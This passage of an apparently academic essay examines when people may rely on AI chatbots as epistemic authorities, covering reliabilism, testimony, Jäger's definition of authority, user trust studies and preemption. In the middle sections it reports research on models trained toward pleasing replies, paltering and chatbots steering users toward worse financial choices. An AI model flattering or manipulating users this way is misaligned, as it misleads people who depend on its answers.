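Bell's longer example comes from the philosopher Amber Ross, who starts from Hardwig's point that laypeople may defer to experts whose reasoning they can neither reproduce nor assess. One of the conditions is that the layperson hasn't done the reasoning. Applied crudely to AI, this would mean that no person or transparent system has performed the AI's task. Bell notes that this would let users accept an opaque answer to a problem they could easily have solved themselves. Ross instead asks whether anyone has performed the task on the scale at which the AI will perform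 it. Bell takes this as a sign that people using the method should go back to the human case and adjust the comparison until it fits.

Bell answers a possible charge of anthropomorphism by saying that the method forbids attributing beliefs or intentions to the AI, since these are among the ways it differs from human speakers. Bell also concedes that the method doesn't directly settle questions about features that human speakers lack, such as how a particular kind of training affects a model's outputs. The differences may weaken the method more than Bell allows. One difference on Bell's list is that people are vulnerable to the consequences of what they tell others. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice can lose a licence, and that is part of the reason for trusting pharmacists. Anyone who treats the chatbot as a pharmacist has to remember that this reason for trust doesn't apply to it.

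Taking answers at face value need not mean believing all of them. Iizuka gives a simple model of a user who filters. Let *a* be the share of the source's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges any given statement correctly, whether it is true or false. The share of accepted statements that are true is then:

*ab* ÷ [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the user accepts 54 of every 60 true statements and 4 of every 40 false ones, so about 93% of what the user accepts is true even though the source is poor. If *b* is only 60%, the figure falls to 69%, and if the user is guessing, it is 60%, the same as the source's. Iizuka admits that nobody yet knew how well people's filters work on AI text, and suspects that an unconscious impression of talking to a person may weaken them. A patient who can't judge claims about ibuprofen has a weak filter anyway,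 so the accuracy of what she accepts depends mostly on *a*.

### Reliability without transparency

Reliabilists make the accuracy of the source central. As Marchal and colleagues state the view, an AI system that reliably tracks the truth yields justified outputs even if it doesn't understand the truth or intend anything. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version of this for opaque medical systems. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Researchers still argue about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain, but patients have good reason to think that it does.

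Opacity still makes reliability harder to establish, because nobody can determine it by inspecting how the system works. A run of correct answers is the obvious evidence, but it can mislead. A system that is 95% accurate would get at least 99 out of 100 questions right about 4% of the time. A blog post, *Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine*, adds that an arbitrary process might be right repeatedly by luck, so reliability also depends on what the process would do in other circumstances. Better evidence would come from rewording the questions, changing details that ought to change the answer, and testing the system on cases that were not in its training data.

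Even a well-established overall accuracy figure may not apply to the patient, just as the overall X-ray score did not apply to people without chest drains. Suppose developers test the chatbot on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drugs, of which 980 concern otherwise healthy adults and 20 concern people with kidney disease. The chatbot gets 10 questions wrong, all of them about kidney disease. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but for people with kidney disease, like this patient, it is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

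This is an instance of the generality problem, probably the best-known objection to reliabilism. The process that produced her answer can be described as a chatbot answering a question, or as a chatbot answering a drug question for someone with kidney disease, and each description has its own accuracy rate. If the description is narrow enough to fit only her question on that day, the rate is either 0% or 100%, which is no help in judging reliability. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose which description to use.

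A workable reply is to choose the narrowest group that shares the features known to affect errors and has enough tests. But narrower groups usually have fewer tests. Ten correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so someone would need to write and check many more questions about kidney disease before the patient could rely on the result. This is a practical difficulty rather than a flaw in the theory, but it means that calling a system reliable is nearly meaningless without specifying the kind of question.

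*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) raises a different concern by separating the reliable transmission of truths from an understanding of why they are true. Hila's own theory of justification includes both. If the patient knows only that a reliable source approved the combination, she can't work out what would change if she doubled the dose. She could ask again, but only if she realized that the dose mattered.

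### The charge of indifference to truth

In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) offers two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first, like Sparrow and Flenady's, starts from the premise that the models can't be accountable for their outputs. The second starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. Mizrahi argues that if language models are bullshit machines in this sense, they don't deserve epistemic respect.

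The charge that AI systems produce bullshit is widespread. *The Polite Liar* (2025) quotes Sparrow and Flenady making it in a discussion of universities that adopt AI writing tools. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* summarizes a well-known version by Hicks and colleagues, who separate "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intent to deceive. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. The paper objects that a statistical system isn't a speaker, so it can't be a bad one.

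Rico Hauswald, Mizrahi's main target, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, whose title contains a good objection. Indifference to truth is a warning sign in people because concern for the truth is much of what keeps their statements accurate. Something else could keep a machine's statements accurate, as it does a thermometer's readings. Wyatt, in *Output first*, accordingly proposes to judge language models by the quality of their outputs and to set Frankfurt's definition aside.

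So the charge depends largely on what training rewards. Indifference may be harmless if training rewards accuracy, but if it rewards replies that people like, the patient has a defeater, because she would probably have got a pleasing answer whether or not it was true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence for this worry. It introduces an index of how indifferent a model is to truth and a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly, made the problem significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step increased some forms of it, especially empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

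Those results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and later training may have changed the size of the effect. They show that indifference to truth can vary with how developers train a model, which fits Hauswald's view better than Mizrahi's. They also suggest that blanket trust is unwise. Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that people can learn even from bullshit when they can check it. Someone who gets a recipe that puts glue in pizza sauce can see the mistake, but the patient has no comparable way to judge the claim about ibuprofen.

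### Whether a source must know what it passes on

Even a reliable chatbot may know nothing, since knowledge normally requires belief and a chatbot may have no beliefs. Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines a principle that would then rule out gaining knowledge solely from the chatbot's testimony: if a hearer believes something solely on a speaker's testimony, and thereby knows it, then the speaker knows it too. This is called a counter-closure principle because it traces knowledge back to its source, whereas ordinary closure principles extend knowledge from premises to conclusions.

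The matching principle for inference has a counterexample. Someone with a 7 p.m. meeting reads 2:58 on a good watch and concludes that there is plenty of time. The time is actually 2:57, so the premise is false and nobody can know it, yet the person surely knows that they are not late. Baggio's explanation is that a similar true premise, that it is about 2:58, was also available and supports the same conclusion. No such premise is available to someone who concludes that a classmate owns a Ford because they wrongly believe that Nogot does, when the real owner is another classmate.

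To discuss testimony, Baggio uses Lackey's case of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately from reliable sources. Her pupils seem to learn that evolution occurred, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. If a chatbot with no beliefs gave the same lesson from the same sources, the pupils would presumably learn just as much.

Baggio's own AI case is less persuasive. An imaginary system, HealthBot-X, suggests that a man with five years of unexplained symptoms has stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and his doctors confirm it. But the doctors review the system's considerations, and an antibody test can settle the matter, so their final belief doesn't seem to rest solely on the machine's statement. Baggio replies that they gained a first level of understanding from the AI before any test result, but at that stage they arguably had only a good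 hypothesis.

Stella's case doesn't refute a weaker principle, which requires only that somebody at the start of the chain know the claim, because biologists do know that evolution occurred. The weaker principle is close to Hardwig's point about chains of citation, and it fits most of what chatbots produce. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to fit because it predicted structures that no biologist had worked out, so nobody at the start of the chain knew them. If biologists can know a structure from AlphaFold's prediction, even the weaker principle fails. The prediction is credible because researchers could compare similar predictions with structures that laboratories had measured, which is the kind of evidence reliabilists ask for.

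A defender of counter-closure could answer that machines don't testify, so they can't be counterexamples to a principle about testimony. Baggio responds by widening the idea of a standard. A heart can't take responsibility for failing, but people can still judge whether it pumps blood reliably under normal conditions, because that is its function. Similarly, they could judge a medical AI by whether it gives accurate health information.

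In the theory that Baggio uses, a thing's function is the effect for which its predecessors were selected. If developers select chatbots partly for replies that users like, pleasing users may be part of a chatbot's function. The chatbot could perform that function by telling the patient what she hoped to read, whether or not it was true.

### What to check on each view

Each view directs the patient to somewhat different evidence about the chatbot.

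| View | What a user should check | What the patient could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony gap | Who answers for the output, and whether they can judge its accuracy | A hospital, pharmacist or regulator that has approved the chatbot for drug questions |
| Instrument view | Whether the output changes with the facts in a stable way, and whether it needs correcting | A different answer when she adds that she has kidney disease |
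| Machine testimony | What one would check about a human speaker, allowing for differences that matter | Correct past answers about medicines, and agreement from a source that didn't learn from the same pages |
| Reliabilism | Accuracy on questions of the same kind | Test results for people with kidney disease |

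## How AI systems gain epistemic authority

Many people who rely on a chatbot treat it as an authority without having looked for any of this evidence, and on some subjects they may be right to. An account of AI authority must therefore explain both how a system becomes a good source for someone and how people come to regard it as one.

### Jäger's definition

Lange adopts the definition of an authority from Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022). An authority must be in a much better position than the person, able to help because of that position, and prepared to do so. The person must also correctly recognise that the authority meets these conditions.

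Correct recognition requires the person to believe that the source can help in this way, and the belief must be true. A pharmacist is not yet an authority for a patient who mistakes the pharmacist for a shop assistant, and a shop assistant does not become one by being mistaken for a pharmacist.

A small advantage doesn't count as a much better position. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, Jäger wouldn't normally call the first an authority for the second. The gap can also be too wide, because a specialist may be unable to help a patient who can't follow the specialist's vocabulary. This is partly why the source has to be "able and prepared" to help as well as knowledgeable.

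Authority also depends on the subject and can change over time. A virologist is not an authority on plumbing. If a doctor who has always given sound advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Higher stakes also call for more care in choosing authorities, so someone whose kidneys could be harmed by a wrong answer has reason to be stricter than someone settling a bet.

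Epistemic goals also differ, since a person may want true beliefs or may want to understand why something is so. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority who doesn't know the answer but helps other people see how their reasons fit together. A chatbot that tells the patient only that two drugs are safe together may give the patient a true belief, but it doesn't help them understand why the combination is safe.

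### Whether an AI system can meet it

Jäger had mainly people in mind, though he notes that we also speak of theories, traditions and instruments as having authority. Lange distinguishes two kinds of account. On the first, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. On the second, functional kind, it only has to be in a position to provide reliable knowledge. Most chatbots would probably not qualify as authorities on the first kind of account, but some AI systems could qualify on the second.

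Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, which defines an epistemic authority as something that provides indications of the truth strong enough that a person should adopt the belief they point to. As Bell reports the argument, people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify, so neither belief nor testimony can be essential to authority. A medical classifier with a low enough error rate would qualify, even if it had no beliefs about the patient.

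Bell objects that Hauswald's definition of epistemic authority is far too broad. The rings of a tree are a very good indication of its age, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority, which reduces authority to reliability.

Jäger's clause about being able and prepared to help offers a way to distinguish chatbots from tree rings. People can use tree rings to settle one question about one tree, and only if they already know how to read them. A chatbot answers whatever question the patient types, in her own language. A critic could object that nothing without intentions can be "prepared" to help, but a pharmacy's recorded phone message has no intentions and is still prepared to give callers its opening hours in the only sense they need.

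Lange also supports the functional view by arguing that accounts requiring beliefs must be wrong, because it seems intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities. This argument is weaker than the other considerations, because the intuition may only reflect how people treat these systems, and people might treat them the same way if the systems were much less accurate.

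Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue for the opposite conclusion. They work within virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower, and their argument against AI expertise runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert must understand the subject and exercise certain intellectual abilities.
2. AI systems do not have this kind of understanding and do not show those abilities.
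3. So AI systems are not experts, however accurate their predictions are.
4. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't oblige people to rely on them as they would on an expert.

According to the paper, a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows that a detector of collapsed lungs does badly on patients without chest drains, and who looks harder at those X-rays, might form such a hybrid with the detector. The patient would not form one with her chatbot, because she can't tell when it is going wrong. *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, sums up the paper as allowing AI at most "weak authority in certain contexts".

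Understanding matters when circumstances change, as when the patient doubles the dose, but this seems to be a reason to test the system on changed doses. If it passed, it would be odd to say the patient couldn't rely on it for those doses, however little it understood.

The two sides may also be closer than they look, because Jäger doesn't require an authority to be an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts on the same ground. They think the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For a user deciding what to believe, the functional account seems more useful, provided that "able to help" means able to help with her kind of question.

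### Earned and perceived authority

Some philosophers define authority solely by the user's opinion. Jäger points out that on such a definition two people who overrate each other could each be the other's authority. He also discusses a case from Lackey, in which someone raised among white supremacists picks their leaders as authorities. On Jäger's own definition those leaders are not authorities, because they are not in a better position to know anything relevant. He admits that this does not help with the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities.

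A source's perceived authority can be greater or less than its earned authority, which is the weight its reliability justifies. A doctor who ignores a well-tested AI system out of pride gives it too little weight.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the traditional press and 29% for social media influencers. Two thirds regularly used AI for help with investing. Trusting and using AI in this way is not necessarily a mistake, since an AI tool might well explain an index fund better than an influencer does.

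Other answers in the same survey are harder to defend. 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation if acting on AI advice went badly. Part of the authority these people see in AI comes from a mistaken belief in regulatory protection.

The survey also found that 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI tool refers to, while 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on its output. Those figures add up to 124%, so if they describe the same group, at least 24% of that group gave both answers, and apparently know they should check the sources but don't intend to.

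### Accuracy and finished answers

The most respectable way for a system to gain perceived authority is to be right. Lange points to systems that read some medical scans more accurately than doctors do, and a user who has seen a system give many correct answers has good evidence that it will answer similar questions correctly. But the user can extend that evidence too far. Lange worries that statistical success can make a system seem infallible, so that users assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. The patient might not mention her kidney disease because she supposes that such a good chatbot would have asked if it mattered.

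Human experts often show that they are unsure or wrong by hesitating or contradicting themselves. Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear markers of failure. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to evaluate familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new kind of difficulty. A reader might distrust a medical website because of its spelling mistakes and flashing adverts, but a chatbot's poor answers are usually as well written as the rest.

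*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for situations where plausible text replaces justification, so the user has an answer without having judged it. The paper argues that users become passive when an answer is presented as finished, with no trace of uncertainty or conflicting evidence. It adds that Epistemia persists even when the system is accurate.

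That last claim makes the idea less alarming. People rely on railway timetables every day without judging the evidence behind them, and they would gain little from judging it. Accepting answers passively becomes a problem when the user needs to notice an error, as the patient would if the chatbot had failed to account for her kidneys.

### Conversation

People trust clocks, calculators and maps because of how these tools are designed and calibrated, and do not generally treat them as authorities in the way they treat experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) attributes the different treatment of generative AI to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a thing as though it had a human mind. The paper focuses especially on chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Users who see that text may conclude that the system understands the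 subject better than they do, and defer to it.

The paper allows that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do. But it warns that a display of reasoning gives users the impression of understanding without knowledge of those limits.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how a chatbot's conversational style affected 477 people, in an experiment that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a list, received an incorrect reply in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

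Participants who got the highly conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Every reply contained misinformation, so participants could not use the style to judge accuracy.

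The experiment also compared four arrangements for checking information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had a button they could click to verify it, some had to click the button before going on, and some had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. Trust fell only among participants who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not reduce it.

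Part of that result may reflect who chose to click, since sceptical people are probably more likely to check, but this doesn't apply to the participants who had no choice. A more serious limitation is that all the answers were wrong, so becoming more suspicious was always the correct response. The experiment therefore can't show whether checking helps people separate good answers from bad ones or only makes them doubt every answer.

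In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin varied a chatbot's etiquette while participants completed a difficult quiz, and found that politeness made people less susceptible to its false statements. This doesn't contradict the finding about conversational style and health claims, since both the chatbot's manner and the task were different. But together the two findings suggest that designers can't predict how a chatbot's manner will affect people from how friendly it seems.

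### Advisers that people dislike or should suspect

In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso asks whether people who prefer human advisers to automated ones, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, also make less use of a machine's advice when they get it. If they do, their aversion might protect them from AI's undue influence.

Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments at City, University of London, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked participants whether they preferred AI or human advisers, then measured how much advice from one or the other influenced them in an investment game with financial incentives. Participants received advice over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In November 2026 the university, now called City St George's, reported that disliking AI did not reduce the influence of AI advice in its investment experiments.

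If people can dislike an AI adviser and still follow it, researchers who measure perceived authority by surveying attitudes may underestimate how much weight AI has in people's decisions. Following a disliked adviser need not be irrational, just as someone can dislike a dentist and still reasonably take the advice to have a tooth out.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a financial reason to prefer the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30.

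So the chatbot could move people towards a mistake at least as easily as away from one. The difference between 20 and 30 may not mean much, because it depends partly on how many people would have chosen correctly without help. If 70% would have, for example, that share could rise by only 30 points but fall by 70.

The chatbot's influence did not appear to fall when the researchers presented it as a bank's tool and disclosed the bank's interest in the outcome, even though Goldman lists such interests among the things a novice should look for. Human advisers paid to be persuasive also steered people towards the promoted fund, but significantly less effectively. The chatbot therefore had more perceived authority than the human advisers, though neither had necessarily earned any.

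### Default answers and institutional backing

People choose to open a chatbot, but search engines that place an AI summary above the results show it to users who haven't asked for it. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

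Those figures do not prove that summaries discourage people from checking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, and people may need fewer clicks for those questions anyway. Still, very few people looked at the sources the summary cited. The rest could come to trust summaries after seeing a run of plausible ones, without ever checking them against their sources.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could take users even further from the evidence. Marchal and colleagues define an *epistemic* agent as one that pursues epistemic goals without sustained human input and shapes what people come to know. If such an agent researches a purchase and then makes it, the user may be relying on dozens of claims that no person has read.

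AI systems also gain authority when employers and professions adopt them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* observes that people already rely on generative AI to summarise patient consultations and assess job applications. A new employee who sees such a system in use will reasonably assume that somebody has tested it. Jäger notes that a town gives its fire chief the power to command because the chief knows about fires. With a workplace AI system, this order can be reversed. The employer has the power to tell staff to use the system, and the staff may then infer that its output is well informed.

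Whether doctors are right to trust an AI system because their hospital bought it depends on why the hospital did so. The purchase is good evidence that the system is reliable if the hospital tried it on several hundred of its own patients and adopted it because it did well, but weak evidence if the hospital wanted to cut costs. If ten hospitals use the system but nine of them copied the first, they don't provide ten endorsements, for the same reason that Goldman discounts experts who only repeat one another.

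### Losing the skill to disagree

Because authority is relative to a person, a system can also gain it when the person gets worse. If the 80% in Jäger's example is an AI system's and the 78% is a doctor's, the system is not yet an authority for the doctor. If the doctor then stops practising the skill and falls to 65%, the system is in a substantially better position than the doctor, although it has not improved.

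A study of colonoscopy suggests that this could happen. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and one measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems that highlight suspicious areas on the screen have generally raised that share in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI.

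The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small.

The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the patients or the workload. It also covers only a few months and one skill. A randomised study that gave the AI to only some doctors and then tested all of them without it would be much better evidence of skill loss.

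If the effect is real, doctors who come to depend on the system have a better reason to follow it, because their unaided judgment is now worse. At the same time, the hospital has fewer people who would notice if the system began to miss things. Lange lists preventing this kind of atrophy among the advantages of weighing an AI's verdict alongside one's own reasons instead of replacing them with it.

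### When users stop checking

People who check a system's answers less often can lose the means to contest it, even if they lose no skill. For example, an office worker might ask a chatbot 100 questions a month and get wrong answers to 5% of them. Checking a wrong answer would always reveal the error.

At first she checks 40 of the 100 answers, chosen at random, and finds two errors a month on average. Then she gets busy and checks only five, so she finds one error every four months on average. The chatbot is as unreliable as before, but it may seem to her to have improved.

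At the lower rate, she checks 15 answers in three months. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that she finds no errors is 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46%. If she had kept checking 40 a month, the chance of finding none in 120 checks would have been about 0.2%.

Three months without finding an error should reassure her only modestly. Suppose she starts out thinking the chatbot's error rate is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. Fifteen clean checks are about 1.9 times as likely at the 1% rate, so her confidence in that rate should rise from 50% to only about 65%. With 120 clean checks, the ratio would be about 140 to 1, and she could be nearly certain that the rate is 1%.

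She has 15 confirmed successes and 285 answers whose accuracy she doesn't know. Counting all 300 as successes because none caused trouble that she knows of is a natural mistake, but it would overstate her evidence. Three hundred confirmed successes would favour the lower error rate by more than 200,000 to 1.

This process can reinforce itself. After a quarter in which she finds few errors, she may decide that even five checks are too many, and with fewer checks she will probably find even fewer errors the next quarter. Some errors come to light without checking, as when a faulty spreadsheet formula produces an absurd total, and that would slow the process. Checking the most doubtful answers would also help, if she can identify them. Neither safeguard works well for errors that look right and cause harm later.

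### The case that reliance simply follows accuracy

Much of the growing reliance on AI could be a sensible response to better systems rather than a mistake. People stopped checking pocket calculators' sums by hand because the calculators were right. On this view, AI's perceived authority has risen because its earned authority has, and people who check less are saving time they once had to spend.

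It is reasonable, up to a point, to check a chatbot less as it becomes more accurate. Suppose an office worker takes two minutes to check an answer and loses an hour to each error she misses. If 5% of answers are wrong, she loses an average of three minutes per unchecked answer, so checking is worthwhile. If the chatbot improves until only 0.625% are wrong, the average loss falls to less than half a minute, and checking every answer would waste time.

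She could not tell from the errors she finds whether this had happened. The table gives average results over four months, or 400 answers.

| Situation | Answers checked each month | Error rate | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 5% | 8 | 12 |
| She checks less | 5 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| The chatbot improves | 40 | 0.625% | 1 | 1.5 |

She finds the same number of errors in the last two rows, but in one of them she misses about thirteen times as many. She can tell which row she is in only if she remembers how often she checked. An institution has the same problem if it counts complaints about its AI system but doesn't record how many outputs anyone has examined.

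The experiments with conversational chatbots and dominated funds count against the strongest version of the opposing case. They show that people's trust can change when accuracy does not, and that people will follow a chatbot to a plainly worse choice. But they can't show how much of the growth in reliance outside the laboratory comes from something other than accuracy. Both explanations could be partly true, since people may start using a system because it is accurate and then, out of habit, fail to notice where it fails.

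Better data could show whether people rely more on AI systems because the systems have become more accurate. Researchers would need to take a random sample of the questions people ask, have independent experts grade the answers, and repeat this every few months while recording how often users accept and check them. If reliance follows accuracy, it should grow most on the subjects where the systems improve most, and users should accept more of the correct answers without accepting more of the wrong ones. If reliance grows just as fast on subjects where accuracy hasn't improved, something else is driving it.

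An experiment could test more directly why AI systems gain authority by varying accuracy and conversational style separately and following the same users for several months. Users who respond to accuracy should gradually rely less on a charming chatbot that is often wrong, if they can see whether its answers were right. The researchers should also measure how well users do without the system at the beginning and end of the study. Otherwise, they could mistake a decline in users' own abilities for evidence that the system had earned more authority.

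## Deferring to an AI or weighing its answer with other evidence

Suppose the patient has good evidence that her chatbot is far more reliable about medicines than she is. It tells her that she can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, but she vaguely remembers a magazine article that warned against mixing painkillers. She could set the article aside and believe the chatbot, a policy that philosophers call preemption. Or she could treat the article as a small reason against the answer, as philosophers who hold the total evidence view recommend. Philosophers developed both views with human experts in mind.

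### Zagzebski's thesis and its root in Raz

Zagzebski proposed preemption as a rule for belief in a 2012 book and restates it briefly in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). Under this rule, an authority's belief in a claim gives a person a new reason to believe it. In Zagzebski's words, the new reason "replaces my other reasons", so the person doesn't weigh it together with the others.

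The patient can still remember the replaced reasons, such as the article, but she doesn't use them in deciding what to believe. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, reports Zagzebski's comparison with a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and may dread a fine, but doesn't weigh either consideration in deciding to stop.

For preemption to apply, the patient must judge, as conscientiously as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski also accepts another test, whether the resulting belief is more likely to survive the patient's conscientious reflection than one she worked out herself. Zagzebski allows that a GPS system can be authoritative for a driver, so a chatbot presumably could be for a patient.

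The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority. Raz's main defence of it, the track-record argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. On some range of questions, a person is wrong more often than an authority.
2. Suppose she makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight.
3. Where the extra weight brings her round to the authority's view, her error rate falls to the authority's.
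4. Where it doesn't, she keeps her own answer and her own, higher error rate.
5. So she will do as well as the authority only if she lets its view replace her own every time.

Zagzebski supports this with studies of people and rats, which Lackey describes. The subjects predict the next flash of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on only 62.5% of flashes if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence. Rats predict green every time and are right on 75%.

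The people in those studies did worse because they departed from the best policy without any evidence about the next flash. Raz's argument similarly assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". If a person overrules an authority only when her own evidence is unusually good, her error rate in those cases may be lower than the authority's, and step 4 fails. The argument is therefore convincing against people who give their own opinions too much weight, but it doesn't show that people who weigh evidence well would do better by deferring.

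Arnon Keren accepts preemption but raises a different objection to the argument. In Raz's example, an investor must either sell shares or keep them, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. Someone who disagrees with an expert could therefore avoid the risk of a false belief by accepting neither answer. Zagzebski replies that experts can suspend judgment too, and that a layperson who follows them in this will still have the better record. She grants that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones may reasonably withhold belief more often.

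### Corrupt communities and predatory experts

Lackey thinks that preemption makes terrible beliefs rational. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she works out alone. She may well be right, because the group gave her the beliefs she reflects with. The more insular the group is, the better its teachings will survive her reflection.

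Recognised authorities can also make outrageous claims. Lackey imagines a trusted pastor who tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject the claim. Zagzebski answers that she can stop regarding the pastor as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a version of preemption but rejects this answer, because the churchgoer would be using reasons that preemption has reduced to zero weight. Grundmann compares these reasons to the red appearance of objects under a red lamp, which is no evidence that the lamp is white, however many red-looking objects someone sees.

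Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) extends the criticism to modified versions of preemption. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* recounts one of Lackey's cases, that of an American gynecologist who used his expertise to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When such a doctor tells a worried patient that the procedure is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him and disregard her own sense that something is wrong, because what counts as standard practice is a medical question.

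Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when a layperson finds out what an authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is telling his patient. She can also work out, without any medical knowledge, that he would say the same thing whether or not he was assaulting her, so his saying it is no evidence that he isn't.

The appeal to sincerity helps little with a chatbot, which may have no beliefs to be insincere about. The other reply applies well to AI systems. If a shopping assistant would recommend its owner's products whether or not they were good, its recommendation is no evidence of quality. But a person must already be suspicious to reason this way. On the total evidence view, slight unease can count from the start, which seems an advantage when the expert may be dangerous.

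### Giving up good reasons

Preemption also seems odd when the person already agrees with the authority. Jäger raised this problem for Zagzebski's position in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Suppose a student proves a theorem and her professor confirms that it is true. Under preemption, she should now believe the theorem solely because the professor does, and no longer because of her proof. She has the same true belief as before, but it no longer rests on her understanding of why it is true. Popowicz follows Jäger in calling this the problem of "unhinging proper bases" in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*.

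Grundmann answers that understanding can come later. The student believes the theorem on the professor's word while she practises her own reasoning without relying on it. Once her reasoning regularly leads her to what the professor has already told her, she is an expert and can rely on it. This is sensible advice for someone whose proofs are often faulty, but it means she can't rely on a sound proof until she has produced many of them.

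The philosopher Katherine Dormandy raises a different objection, about how well supported the belief is. A hiker who has read about alpine flowers, for example, might think the purple ones in a meadow are Bavarian gentians, and the botanist leading the tour might agree. If the hiker then relies only on the botanist, and the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the belief loses its entire basis. It would have survived if the hiker had kept relying on the reading as well. Dormandy adds that someone who has done independent research often deserves to be more confident than someone who has only the expert's word.

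She proposes that people base a belief on the authority's word together with any supporting reasons of their own. They still have their opposing reasons, but these have no force because the authority has presumably considered them already. This is close to Raz's view of action, in which authorities replace only the reasons against doing what they require.

Defenders of preemption reply that the botanist has probably read the same books, so the hiker would be counting the same evidence twice. That is a good reason for the hiker not to become more confident because of the field guide, but the guide can still make the belief more stable. If the botanist were discredited, the guide would still support the belief, even if the botanist had relied on the same guide.

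### Restricted preemption

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower thesis. In Hexsel's summary, they hold that a layperson who learns how confident an authority is in a claim has a reason to be equally confident. Her own evidence from the authority's field then stops counting, unless she has a reason to think the authority has ignored it. Evidence from outside the field counts as usual.

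On this account, the authority's judgment is a defeater of the kind that weakens a source. It doesn't show that the magazine article was false, but it shows the patient that somebody better at evaluating such evidence has already done so. Grundmann argues for the thesis as follows:

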